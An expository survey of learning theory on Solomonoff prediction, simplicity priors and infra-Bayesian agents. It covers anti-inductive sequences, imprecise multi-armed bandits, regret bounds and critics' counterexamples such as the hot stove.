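Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, finds a conflict between the standard replies to the two problems. One reply to the dependence on language is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, and one reply to uncomputability is that computable approximations exist. But these approximations don't always converge, so a defender can't rely on both replies at once.

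### The anti-inductive sequence

In another comment, Kosoy described how, for any given prior, there is a sequence that defeats it. At every step, the prior gives the sequence's next bit a probability of at most 1/2. She called such a sequence "anti-inductive".

Suppose an agent expects a coin of fixed but unknown bias and thinks every bias equally likely. If ties go to 1, the sequence that defeats this agent is E1. The first bit is a 1, because the agent gives both bits a probability of 1/2. The agent then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is a 0. That restores the tie, so the third bit is a 1. The probabilities the agent gives to the bits of E1 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, and they never rise above 1/2.

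Adding E1 to the prior doesn't solve the problem. If E1 gets half the weight, the agent gives a first 1 a probability of 0.75. The new anti-inductive sequence therefore starts with a 0, which rules out E1, and then continues to go against the agent's predictions from the remaining hypotheses.

The prior gives the first n bits of its anti-inductive sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it gives the whole sequence probability 0. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that a Bayesian has guarantees only for environments that match something in the prior, and this sequence doesn't. Producing the sequence takes only slightly more computation than running the prior, so another agent that could run the prior could produce it.

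The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for calculating how strongly data support a hypothesis. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) starts from Putnam's argument to ask whether a universal prediction method is possible. The sequence built against a computable forecaster is itself computable, so no computable forecaster can learn every computable sequence.

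Solomonoff's own prior escapes this argument because the sequence built against it is uncomputable. A commenter pointed out that some of its hypotheses are as hard to compute as the prior itself, since both can be approximated from below. Kosoy replied that this class of hypotheses is not closed under natural operations, such as negating a function. Anyone with access to the prior's forecasts can easily construct an environment that the prior doesn't cover.

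Sterkenburg shows that the forecasts themselves can't be approximated from below. If they could, a program could print 1s until the approximation gave another 1 a probability above 1/2, then print a 0 and start again. The forecasts would then be badly wrong infinitely often on a computable sequence, which is impossible because Solomonoff's forecaster eventually gets every computable sequence right.

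An infra-Bayesian agent can't predict every sequence either, but if only the odd bits are chosen adversarially, it can still learn to predict the even bits using the hypothesis EVEN ZEROS.

### Weights on properties instead of whole worlds

Kosoy's replacement for the bounded version of Solomonoff's prior puts weights on properties that are simple to describe and easy to compute. The agent only has to assume that the universe has some such properties that it can exploit, not that the whole universe is simple to describe and easy to compute.

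Weighting each property by the length of its description, the obvious choice, favours vague hypotheses. Total ignorance, "anything can happen", has about the shortest description there is. If it takes 2 bits and E1 takes 12, total ignorance has 1,024 times E1's weight. As with OPEN END, this doesn't change which bit the agent predicts. But if total ignorance keeps its full weight, as it does when the off-history reward is 1, a bet on E1's bit is worth only about 0.001, so the agent would take almost any guaranteed payment instead.

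Kosoy's 2025 comment under Gelb's post suggests a different source for the weights. Start with an intractable simplicity prior, such as Solomonoff's. Then replace each hypothesis with a tractable set that contains it, and let the set take over its weight. Suppose the original prior contains five programs:

| Program | Bits | Replacement | Weight, in units of 2⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12 | E1 alone | 256 |
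| SWITCH | 20 | SWITCH alone | 1 |
| Even bits are 0, odd bits need a huge calculation | 16 | EVEN ZEROS | 16 |
| Even bits are 0, odd bits need a different huge calculation | 18 | EVEN ZEROS | 4 |
| Alternates for 200 steps, then needs a huge calculation | 17 | OPEN END | 8 |

The agent can run the first two programs, so they stay as they are. It can't run the other three, but it can use a rule that each of them satisfies. Dividing by the total of 285 gives weights of about 0.90 for E1, 0.07 for EVEN ZEROS, 0.03 for OPEN END and 0.004 for SWITCH.

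The replacement sets can also include environments that had no weight in the original prior. If no program can compute the probabilities of E2's process, E2 doesn't appear in Solomonoff's prior. But E2 still belongs to OPEN END because it alternates for 200 steps, and OPEN END gets its weight from a different environment.

Each set has at least as much weight as any program it replaces. An agent whose average regret is ε therefore has a regret of at most ε / w on a set that replaced a program of weight w, by the last step of Gelb's proof. Using sets for tractability weakens the benchmark instead, because regret on a set compares the agent's reward with what the set guarantees, which may be much less than someone who could run the program would earn.

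Under this account, total ignorance gets only the weight of programs that have no better replacement, but the account doesn't determine which replacement to use. EVEN ZEROS contains the third program in the table, but so do total ignorance and the set for the weaker rule that every tenth bit is 0. A designer would presumably want the most informative set that the agent has enough computing power to use, and there may be several that are informative in different ways. The designer also can't calculate the original weights exactly, so the account is more useful for interpreting the weights than for finding them.

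### A belief that the world is simple

The most direct justification for favouring E1 is that simple worlds are more likely to exist. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes that a computer produces our world by running a program chosen uniformly at random. Random choice would select E1's 12-bit program 256 times as often as SWITCH's 20-bit one, so anyone who accepts the assumption should expect E1's bit at step 201. E2 also gets a positive weight if its process is a fair coin, because a short program can describe the coin's probabilities. If the process is uncomputable, E2 gets zero weight, and no amount of evidence could make the agent believe in it.

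The 256 to 1 ratio comes largely from the assumption. It depends on the language of the computer that runs the programs, and there is no evidence about which language that would be. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that Solomonoff's theory can't justify Occam's razor, because its apparent preference for simplicity is really the assumption that the data come from an effective (roughly, computable) process. Both E1 and SWITCH satisfy that assumption, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

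Learning theory can show, without assuming a simple world, that wrong rules with short descriptions are unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. This result depends only on the number of rules, so it doesn't support Occam's razor. For example, there are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits. If each wrong rule of that length is right about a random example 90% of the time, the chance that any of them fits 200 independent examples is at most 4,096 × 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 3 in a million. Any 4,096 rules chosen in advance would have the same guarantee, however complicated they were. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, agree that such results offer no epistemic justification for Occam's razor, and trace this conclusion back to work by Judea Pearl in 1978.

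The result doesn't apply to the reader's example anyway. If E1 is true, SWITCH predicts the first 200 bits correctly and all later ones incorrectly. The first 200 bits are not a random sample of the whole sequence, so a perfect record on them is no evidence about step 201.

*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* finds Solomonoff's approach unsatisfying on its own and looks for the preference for simplicity in hierarchical priors, where the agent first divides its weight among kinds of hypothesis and then within each kind. It might give 1/2 to patterns that never break and 1/2 to patterns that break once. E1 is the only pattern here that never breaks, while SWITCH shares its half with patterns that break at other times, so E1 gets more weight without any reference to program length. However, in the symbols *a* and *b*, SWITCH is the pattern that never breaks, and E1 has to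 share its half. The agent still needs a reason to divide up the hypotheses one way rather than the other.

### Asking less of the agent on complex hypotheses

On the other reading in Kosoy's 2025 comment, the weights only set how much regret the agent is allowed on each hypothesis and don't represent beliefs. The agent is allowed more regret on complex hypotheses, which are harder to learn.

With Solomonoff's weights, an average regret of one in a million guarantees that the agent's regret on E1 is at most 0.004. The same average only limits regret on SWITCH to about 1.05, which is no help because regret never exceeds 1. At step 201, the agent predicts E1's bit because a mistake under E1 counts 256 times as much as a mistake under SWITCH. If SWITCH is true, the agent has lost one bet and can predict every later bit correctly. On this reading, E2 needs no weight of its own, because the agent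 only has to meet the standard for a set that contains E2, and under OPEN END an agent that doesn't randomise can guarantee nothing on the next bit.

This avoids the claim that simple worlds are more common. It also explains why some hypotheses must get less weight, because an agent can't anticipate a break at every possible step. But it doesn't explain why SWITCH should be one of those hypotheses. Considered on its own, SWITCH is as easy to learn as E1, since a single bit at step 201 would refute either one. A designer who cared more about doing well under SWITCH could reverse the weights and get an equally valid regret guarantee.

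Kosoy also mentions that an agent could have Knightian uncertainty about the prior itself, using a set of priors instead of one. The resulting regret measure includes both average and worst-case regret as special cases. If an agent used this idea for the two programming languages, each prediction would have a worst-case probability of only 1/257 of being right, so the agent would still have no reason to prefer either bit.

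### A convention that depends on language

Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's prior. The prior is reliable because it gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight, and a prior that favours SWITCH can do that too. With suitable machines, a biased coin can generate the same class of priors as a fair one, and then the length of a program no longer determines its weight. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, a program of twelve 1s has a weight of about 0.28, while a program of twelve 0s has a weight of one in a trillion.

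On this view, the agent's preference for E1 over SWITCH is an assumption that its designer built in. Sterkenburg recommends asking which assumptions suit the situation instead of trying to approximate a universal prior. If E2's process is uncomputable, no computable forecaster can model it perfectly, and the designer has to decide which of its features are worth looking for.

Goodman's answer to "grue" was that we should prefer words like "green" because people have long used them in predictions. That would favour E1, since our languages have words for 0 and 1 but none for *a* and *b*. A machine whose sensor reports 0s and 1s would also need a counter to use *a* and *b*. These are reasonable grounds for a designer to choose E1, but they depend on facts about people and sensors that the 200 bits don't contain, and they can't show that the future will be simple to describe in our vocabulary.

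A better measure of simplicity might narrow the choice. Manifund's *theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on lta*, a funding application, proposes to look for one by building on Kosoy's recent work on "frugal compositional languages". It points out that program length is uncomputable and doesn't properly order hypotheses that are close in complexity. Comparing E1 and SWITCH requires ordering hypotheses of this kind.

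### Whether every prior is a form of Occam's razor

Any prior on an infinite list favours simple hypotheses in a weak sense. The weights sum to 1, so at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or more. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so the list must also contain programs longer than all of these, and each of those has a weight below 0.001. If E1 has a weight of 0.001, it therefore outweighs all but at most 999 of its rivals, including every sufficiently complex one.

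The same is true of SWITCH if it has a weight of 0.001, and this holds in every programming language. An agent can give SWITCH a weight of 0.4 and E1 a weight of 0.001 and still favour simplicity in this sense, because the rule applies only far enough down the list.

Any prior also defines its own measure of simplicity. If we assign each hypothesis with prior weight w a code of about log₂(1/w) bits, SWITCH gets a code of 1 or 2 bits and E1 gets one of about 10. The prior then favours short codes, as Solomonoff's does. Sterkenburg argues more generally that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and that the advice to prefer simple hypotheses therefore has no definite content until someone says which measures are legitimate.

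## Slot machines with partly unknown odds

An agent can do without weights on its hypotheses if its designer limits which hypotheses it has to consider. The clearest results are about bandits, which are repeated choices among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy introduced a version in which each hypothesis gives each machine a credal set of outcomes. The agent knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. Each round has three steps:

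1. The agent picks a machine.
2. An adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis gives that machine.
3. The agent sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and works out its reward.

The adversary can pick a different distribution every round and react to the agent's earlier choices. The journal version, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the world that are hard to model.

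Regret is again measured against the payoff per round that a true hypothesis h guarantees, written V(h). More than one hypothesis can be true. If a machine always pays 0.8, "it pays at least 0.6" and "it pays at least 0.8" are both true, and an agent with low regret on both has to earn about 0.8 per round.

### Following the highest guarantee

An agent can use a simple method that needs no weights on its hypotheses. Suppose it has ten hypotheses, a million rounds and rewards between 0 and 1. It follows the hypothesis with the highest guarantee by playing that hypothesis's best machine. If its total reward from doing so falls 1,860 below the guaranteed total, it drops the hypothesis and moves on to the one with the next-highest guarantee.

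The chance that bad luck makes the agent drop the true hypothesis is less than 1 in 1,000, by a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows rewards to depend on the past. As long as the agent keeps the true hypothesis, it always follows one whose guarantee is at least as high as the true one's. The hypothesis it follows may be false, but following it adds no regret while the rewards match its guarantee. For example, an agent earning the 0.9 that a false hypothesis guarantees is doing better than a true guarantee of 0.7. Each hypothesis adds at most about 1,860 to the agent's regret, so its total regret is at most about 18,600, or 0.019 per round, whichever hypothesis is true.

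With 1,000 hypotheses, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.86 on regret per round, which is useless because regret per round can't exceed 1. In this method, the short list of hypotheses replaces the prior. The agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, then assumes that the hypothesis with the best worst case is true. Learning theorists call this second step "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

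If there are few machines, the agent doesn't need hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak point out that it can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for slot machines controlled by an adversary. Exp3's regret grows roughly as √(KT) for K machines and T rounds. With a million machines and a million rounds, this guarantee is useless too, so the agent needs hypotheses that connect the machines to one another.

### Hypotheses with a few unknown numbers

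Kosoy's traffic example has infinitely many machines. Two roads leave a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Every day, a controller sets how long the lights at the two crossings stay red and green, and each combination of durations counts as a machine. The reward is higher when drivers wait less.

A hypothesis here consists of two numbers, the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema. It leaves open how that total divides between the two destinations, because the split may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A Bayesian would need a probability for every way the trips might divide. Kosoy's controller needs neither those probabilities nor a prior over the two numbers, and its regret still grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

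Her algorithm also follows the hypothesis with the highest guarantee, but one average outcome can rule out many hypotheses at once. The agent keeps playing the same machine until the average is precise enough to shrink the set of remaining hypotheses substantially. It then discards those that don't fit and chooses again. The number of times it has to do this is limited, because each cut removes at least a fixed share of the set's volume. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with √T, the regret is at most

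(R / S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √T

D is the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses, and W is the number of equations that each hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome. S is small if those equations only just touch the range of possible outcomes. R measures how unevenly the equations respond to changes in the hypothesis. Kosoy's thesis gives examples in which no bound of the form T^q with q < 1 can hold without depending on R or S.

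In another of her examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The patient has three symptoms, one of which is unpredictable, and five unknown numbers describe the other two. Here D = 10, W = 5, S = 1 and R is at most 12, so the formula gives about 4,600 × √T. The monthly average drops below 1 only after about 21 million months. The theorem describes how fast regret grows, but it doesn't help predict how a real patient's treatment would go.

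Regret bounds depend on the form of the hypotheses as well as their number. Kosoy's theorem requires hypotheses stated as equations, such as "the expected total is 0.7". She found that classes defined by inequalities, such as "the expected reward is at least 0.6", often have poor regret bounds. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a post about the thesis, she explains that the thesis's title has "imprecise" instead of "infra-Bayesian" because the bound covers the worst hypothesis in the class, so the result isn't "Bayesian" in any non-trivial sense.

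### Measuring how hard a class is to learn

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extends this to classes of any shape. An action can now be a whole policy for an episode of several moves. For example, a robot might have precise probabilities for its own movements but only a set of distributions for what the people around it will do.

Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of a class with a decision-estimation coefficient, adapted from work by Dylan Foster and colleagues on ordinary hypotheses. A good choice of action should either earn a high reward or help to show which hypothesis is true. The coefficient is the reward that an agent may have to give up while learning almost nothing:

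dec(ε) = max over M, min over p, max over μ of E[V(h) − r(a)], subject to E[d²(M(a), h(a))] ≤ ε²

- M is the agent's current estimate, which gives one distribution of outcomes for each action a, and r(a) is the expected reward of a under that estimate.
- p contains the probabilities with which the agent chooses its action.
- μ gives weights to the hypotheses, with a total of at most 1. The averages E are over hypotheses weighted by μ and actions drawn from p.
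- d² is the squared distance from M(a) to the nearest distribution in the set h(a). For two distributions P and Q it is half the sum of (√P(o) − √Q(o))² over all outcomes o, known as the squared Hellinger distance.

The weights μ are not a prior. The agent doesn't choose them, and the formula uses whichever weights are worst for it.

Suppose there are two machines and two hypotheses. LEFT requires the left machine to pay 1 with probability at least 0.6 and places no constraint on the right machine, and RIGHT does the reverse. Under either hypothesis, playing the constrained machine guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.6 per round. The agent estimates that each machine pays half the time, so it expects to fall 0.1 short of the guarantee in each round.

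If the agent plays only the left machine, the results can't provide evidence against RIGHT. μ can then put all its weight on RIGHT, and the agent could lose the full 0.1. If the agent plays both machines equally often, the average squared distance is about 0.0025 for either hypothesis. With ε = 0.01, the total weight can then be at most 0.0001 / 0.0025 = 0.04, so the weighted loss is only 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. For small ε, the worst estimate for this class is closer to 0.6 and gives a coefficient of about 2ε.

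The main upper bound says that an agent which chooses p to minimise this loss has

regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β / T)

Here β limits the total squared distance between the agent's estimates and the true hypothesis, and α limits how far the estimates exceed the actual rewards. Each limit may fail with probability δ. The agent needs both limits because an estimate can fit the true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the true hypothesis is only that a machine pays at least 0.7, and the machine actually pays 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is 0.1 too high.

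The estimates come from a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the estimates stray from it. A pessimistic bettor profits if the estimates promise too much reward. As in that forecaster, no bettor can keep winning for long. With N hypotheses, this gives

β = ln(2N / δ)

For δ = 0.001, β is 14.5 with 1,000 hypotheses and 28.3 with a billion. The penalty for a longer list of hypotheses therefore grows only with the logarithm of its length, whereas with the simple method it grew in proportion to the length.

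Appel and Kosoy call the bettors' starting wealth, which gives each hypothesis equal weight, a "prior". But these weights only set how quickly each bettor can influence the estimates, and the regret bound holds for every hypothesis separately. For LEFT and RIGHT, with a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.019 per round. The simple method does better here, with about 0.004, because there are only two hypotheses to try.

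The lower bound applies when dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than ε^q for some q between 0 and 1. For any algorithm, some hypothesis in the class then causes regret of at least the order of

T × dec(e), with e = (1 / √(T ln T))^(1/(1−q))

Ignoring the cost of estimation and logarithmic factors, the two bounds compare as follows:

| dec(ε) shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
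| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds leave a gap, but they determine which classes an agent can learn at a rate of T^q with q < 1. An agent can achieve this rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and good enough estimates are available. No algorithm can achieve it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

For Kosoy's linear bandits, the new theory replaces the factor D² with D, a tenfold improvement in the patient example. It also covers games with H moves per episode, S states and A actions, where regret over T episodes grows as H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. With 10 moves, 5 states and 2 actions, that is about 158√T, or an average of 0.16 per episode over a million episodes. An earlier bound by Tian and colleagues grew as T^(2/3).

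### The cost of computing the next move

These bounds are stated in rounds and don't limit computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm that also runs in polynomial time, for linear bandits in which the machines and the outcomes each form a ball.

The first version of the algorithm plays each machine in blocks of n rounds, so the average outcome of a block is accurate to about 1/√n. The agent can learn something substantial from only about ln n blocks, and each of these may add up to n to the regret. The other blocks add about √n each, so the total regret over T rounds is roughly n ln n + T/√n. The best choice is n = T^(2/3), which makes the regret grow as T^(2/3) too. The improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are far enough from what the agent expected, which reduces the regret to about √T. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers'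 notes. No algorithm can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

Small changes to the class make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. This is a serious restriction because many practical problems have such a list. Learning can remain hard even if the algorithm is told which machine is best under any given hypothesis.

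### Limits on the class, and sets of priors

Kosoy wrote in a 2025 comment that a uniform regret bound, one that holds equally for every hypothesis, typically requires a limit on how complex the hypotheses can be. For example, the class of all sequences that start with a finite string of bits and continue with 0s forever is countable, so an agent can learn it. But for any number of rounds T, the class contains a sequence beginning with each possible string of T bits. Averaged over these strings, any way of guessing gets half the bits wrong, so some hypothesis causes at least T/2 expected errors.

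If the designer allows only strings of up to 20 bits, an agent that always predicts 0 makes at most 20 errors, whichever hypothesis is true. Without that limit, the same agent makes at most L errors on a string of L bits, so the bound has to vary with L. Kosoy describes this kind of non-uniform bound. Gelb's proof showed that a prior is another way to get a non-uniform bound.

With the set of priors that Kosoy suggested in place of a single one, the agent would minimise

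the maximum, over priors w in the set, of Σ w(h) × Reg(π, h)

A set with one prior gives the average regret, and the set of all priors gives the worst-case regret. Suppose policy A has regrets of 0.02 and 0.30 on two hypotheses, and policy B has 0.10 and 0.18. With a weight of 0.9 on the first hypothesis, A has the lower average regret, 0.048 against 0.108. If the weight can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, B is better, because its highest average regret is 0.14 and A's is 0.16. The agent prefers A only if the lower end of the range is above 0.6, so the designer still has to choose the range.

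Pathak described a similar measure for single environments, suggested that it might be what Kosoy meant, and asked what results exist for it. Someone replied that his version did not address realizability. It compares the agent with the best policy for each environment, so the true environment still has to be in the class. Kosoy's version avoids this requirement because its hypotheses are sets of environments.

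### An agent that avoids traps

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on bandits with two machines. In one test, the first machine pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change every round. The agent puts all the possibilities in one set, without a prior over them, and always plays the second machine, which guarantees an expected payout of at least 0.4 per round.

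The researchers compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Some of these Bayesian agents chose the first machine. An agent that chooses the second machine loses at most 0.3 per round compared with choosing the better machine, while one that chooses the first can lose up to 0.5. However, the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine. The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing in this test, and would stay with the second machine even if the first paid more for the whole run.

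In another test, the agent does have to learn which of two machines is better. One pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The regret figures imply that this chance is 1% and that each run has 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which machine is better, but no weights for whether the world is safe or risky. Some of the Bayesian agents are "greedy", meaning they always choose the action with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current probabilities and acts as if it were true.

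| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior weight on "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
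| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian who is almost sure the world is safe, but no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. When most worlds are safe, it does much worse than the Bayesians. It learns which machine is better but then avoids it, losing 0.4 in nearly every round.

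The Bayesian's failure depends on an extreme prior. If the Bayesian gives "risky" a weight of w, the better machine is worth about 0.7 − 10w, against 0.3 for the other. Any weight above 0.04 therefore makes a greedy Bayesian cautious once it knows which machine is better. The experiment shows the danger of one badly wrong prior, since a Bayesian with equal weights would have avoided the failure.

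The program handles only small sets of hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes, and rounds that don't affect one another. Aryal and colleagues also note that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This doesn't conflict with the √T bounds, because Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with a policy that knows the actual world, including whether it is safe.

### The policy that fails on 010101...

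A regret bound covers only the environments that some hypothesis allows. In 2023, a critic of infra-Bayesianism gave an example of what can go wrong in other environments. In each round, an agent chooses between X, which has a loss of 0, and Y, which has a loss of 1, and then sees a 0 or a 1 that its choice doesn't affect. The agent plays Y as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0, and plays X forever after the first exception.

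Suppose the agent's hypotheses are all ordinary bandits, in which each observation has a fixed probability for each action. The pattern 010101... soon breaks under any of them, so the agent plays Y at most about 2.2 times on average. Its regret per round therefore tends to zero on the whole class. But in a world that does produce 010101..., the agent loses 1 every round, although X is always better.

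Adding the alternating sequence to the class solves only this case. The policy could still fail on the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1). No hypothesis with finitely many states produces that sequence, so a class of such hypotheses wouldn't rule out this failure.

Replacing the bandits with infra-Bayesian ones doesn't solve the problem by itself. In an example where each 1 the agent sees lowers its reward by 10, in addition to the loss from playing Y, an adversary has to show the agent a 0 every other round to keep it playing Y. These 0s raise the agent's reward by 5 per round on average, while playing Y lowers it by only 1, so an adversary who is free to choose would show only 1s. If the hypothesis limits the probability of a 1 to 0.99, the pattern breaks after at most 200 rounds on average. Either way, the policy has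 low regret on every hypothesis but still loses 1 per round unnecessarily in the world of 010101...

Partial regularities can rule out such failures, though. Suppose the class includes the hypothesis that every odd-numbered observation is 0, with the others unspecified. Playing X then limits the loss to 5 per round, while the faulty policy can lose 6, so it no longer has low regret.

The critic showed that this also works for the square-free sequence, using the hypothesis that every observation at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0. The adversary could show 1s at the remaining two thirds of positions. If it shows them only at square-free positions, about 60.8% of the total, it gives up 0.59 per round but makes the agent waste 1, so the faulty policy has a regret of about 0.41 per round on this hypothesis. The agent needs only a rule that accounts for most of the 0s, not a full description of the sequence.

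A prior doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside the class either. In another of the critic's examples, the observations spell out a Morse code message that promises a long run of 0s if the agent plays Y until round 1,000. When the 0s don't appear, a new message contains an apology and the same promise for round 10,000. If the prior favours hypotheses in which such messages are true over others that produce Morse code, the agent can keep obeying for nearly a fifth of its expected lifetime.

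The critic thought that a simplicity prior might prevent this for both ordinary and infra-Bayesian agents. There is some evidence for this in simple prediction. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's forecaster learns to predict 0 at every even step, including when the odd bits are uncomputable. EVEN ZEROS makes this regularity easy to learn, but a forecaster can sometimes learn it without EVEN ZEROS.

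### The hot stove

The critic's best-known example is about an agent that has burned its hand on a hot stove many times. Suppose touching the stove causes a loss of 1 per round, and everything else that happens to the agent can cause a loss of up to 10. The agent has no hypothesis about those other events, so the best it can guarantee is a loss of at most 10 per round, by not touching the stove.

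If it rains and the agent stubs its toe, events match the worst case and another burn would count as regret. But suppose the weather clears, the agent finds a coin, and the loss from other events stays at only 6 per round. The agent could then touch the stove every round and its loss would be 7, still less than 10. Unrelated good luck has removed any reason the regret bound gave it to avoid the stove.

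An obvious remedy is to add hypotheses which say that other events cause an average loss of at most c, for many values of c. The critic objected that each hypothesis must specify the period to average over. If the limit applies to every 100 rounds, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate it. If the limit applies to the agent's whole lifetime, the hypothesis depends on the discount factor γ, and the class may stop being learnable. For example, such a hypothesis could say that the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and then turns things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove. If the change came after 10,000 burns instead, the test would take only a small part of a long enough life.

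Kosoy agreed that a regret bound alone doesn't stop the agent from touching the stove, but she expected natural algorithms to behave better than the bound requires. Like her own bandit algorithm, they would occasionally pick a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and follow the policy that is best under that hypothesis. Such an algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so were worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis.

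This depends on what counts as a hypothesis's best policy. Suppose a good observation adds a loss of 0 and a bad one adds 1, while action *a* adds 0 and action *b* adds 0.1. Under total ignorance, always playing *a* is optimal. Playing *b* after each good observation is also optimal, because the agent has already lost 1 less than in the worst case. Kosoy considered requiring policies that also respond well when the adversary does less than its worst, but then noticed that this can't hold for every true hypothesis at once. Under a more specific hypothesis, *b* might cause good observations, and both hypotheses could be true while requiring different policies.

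The critic accepted that every agent has to explore and will sometimes burn itself on the stove, but found it strange that good weather could undo a lesson the agent had already learned. Kosoy tentatively replied that the agent may never fully learn that lesson. If its prior is rich enough, it always contains some hypothesis in which touching the stove has a hidden benefit, so the agent may have to keep exploring. An agent with a perfect model of its environment would not need to explore, and good luck would never surprise it.
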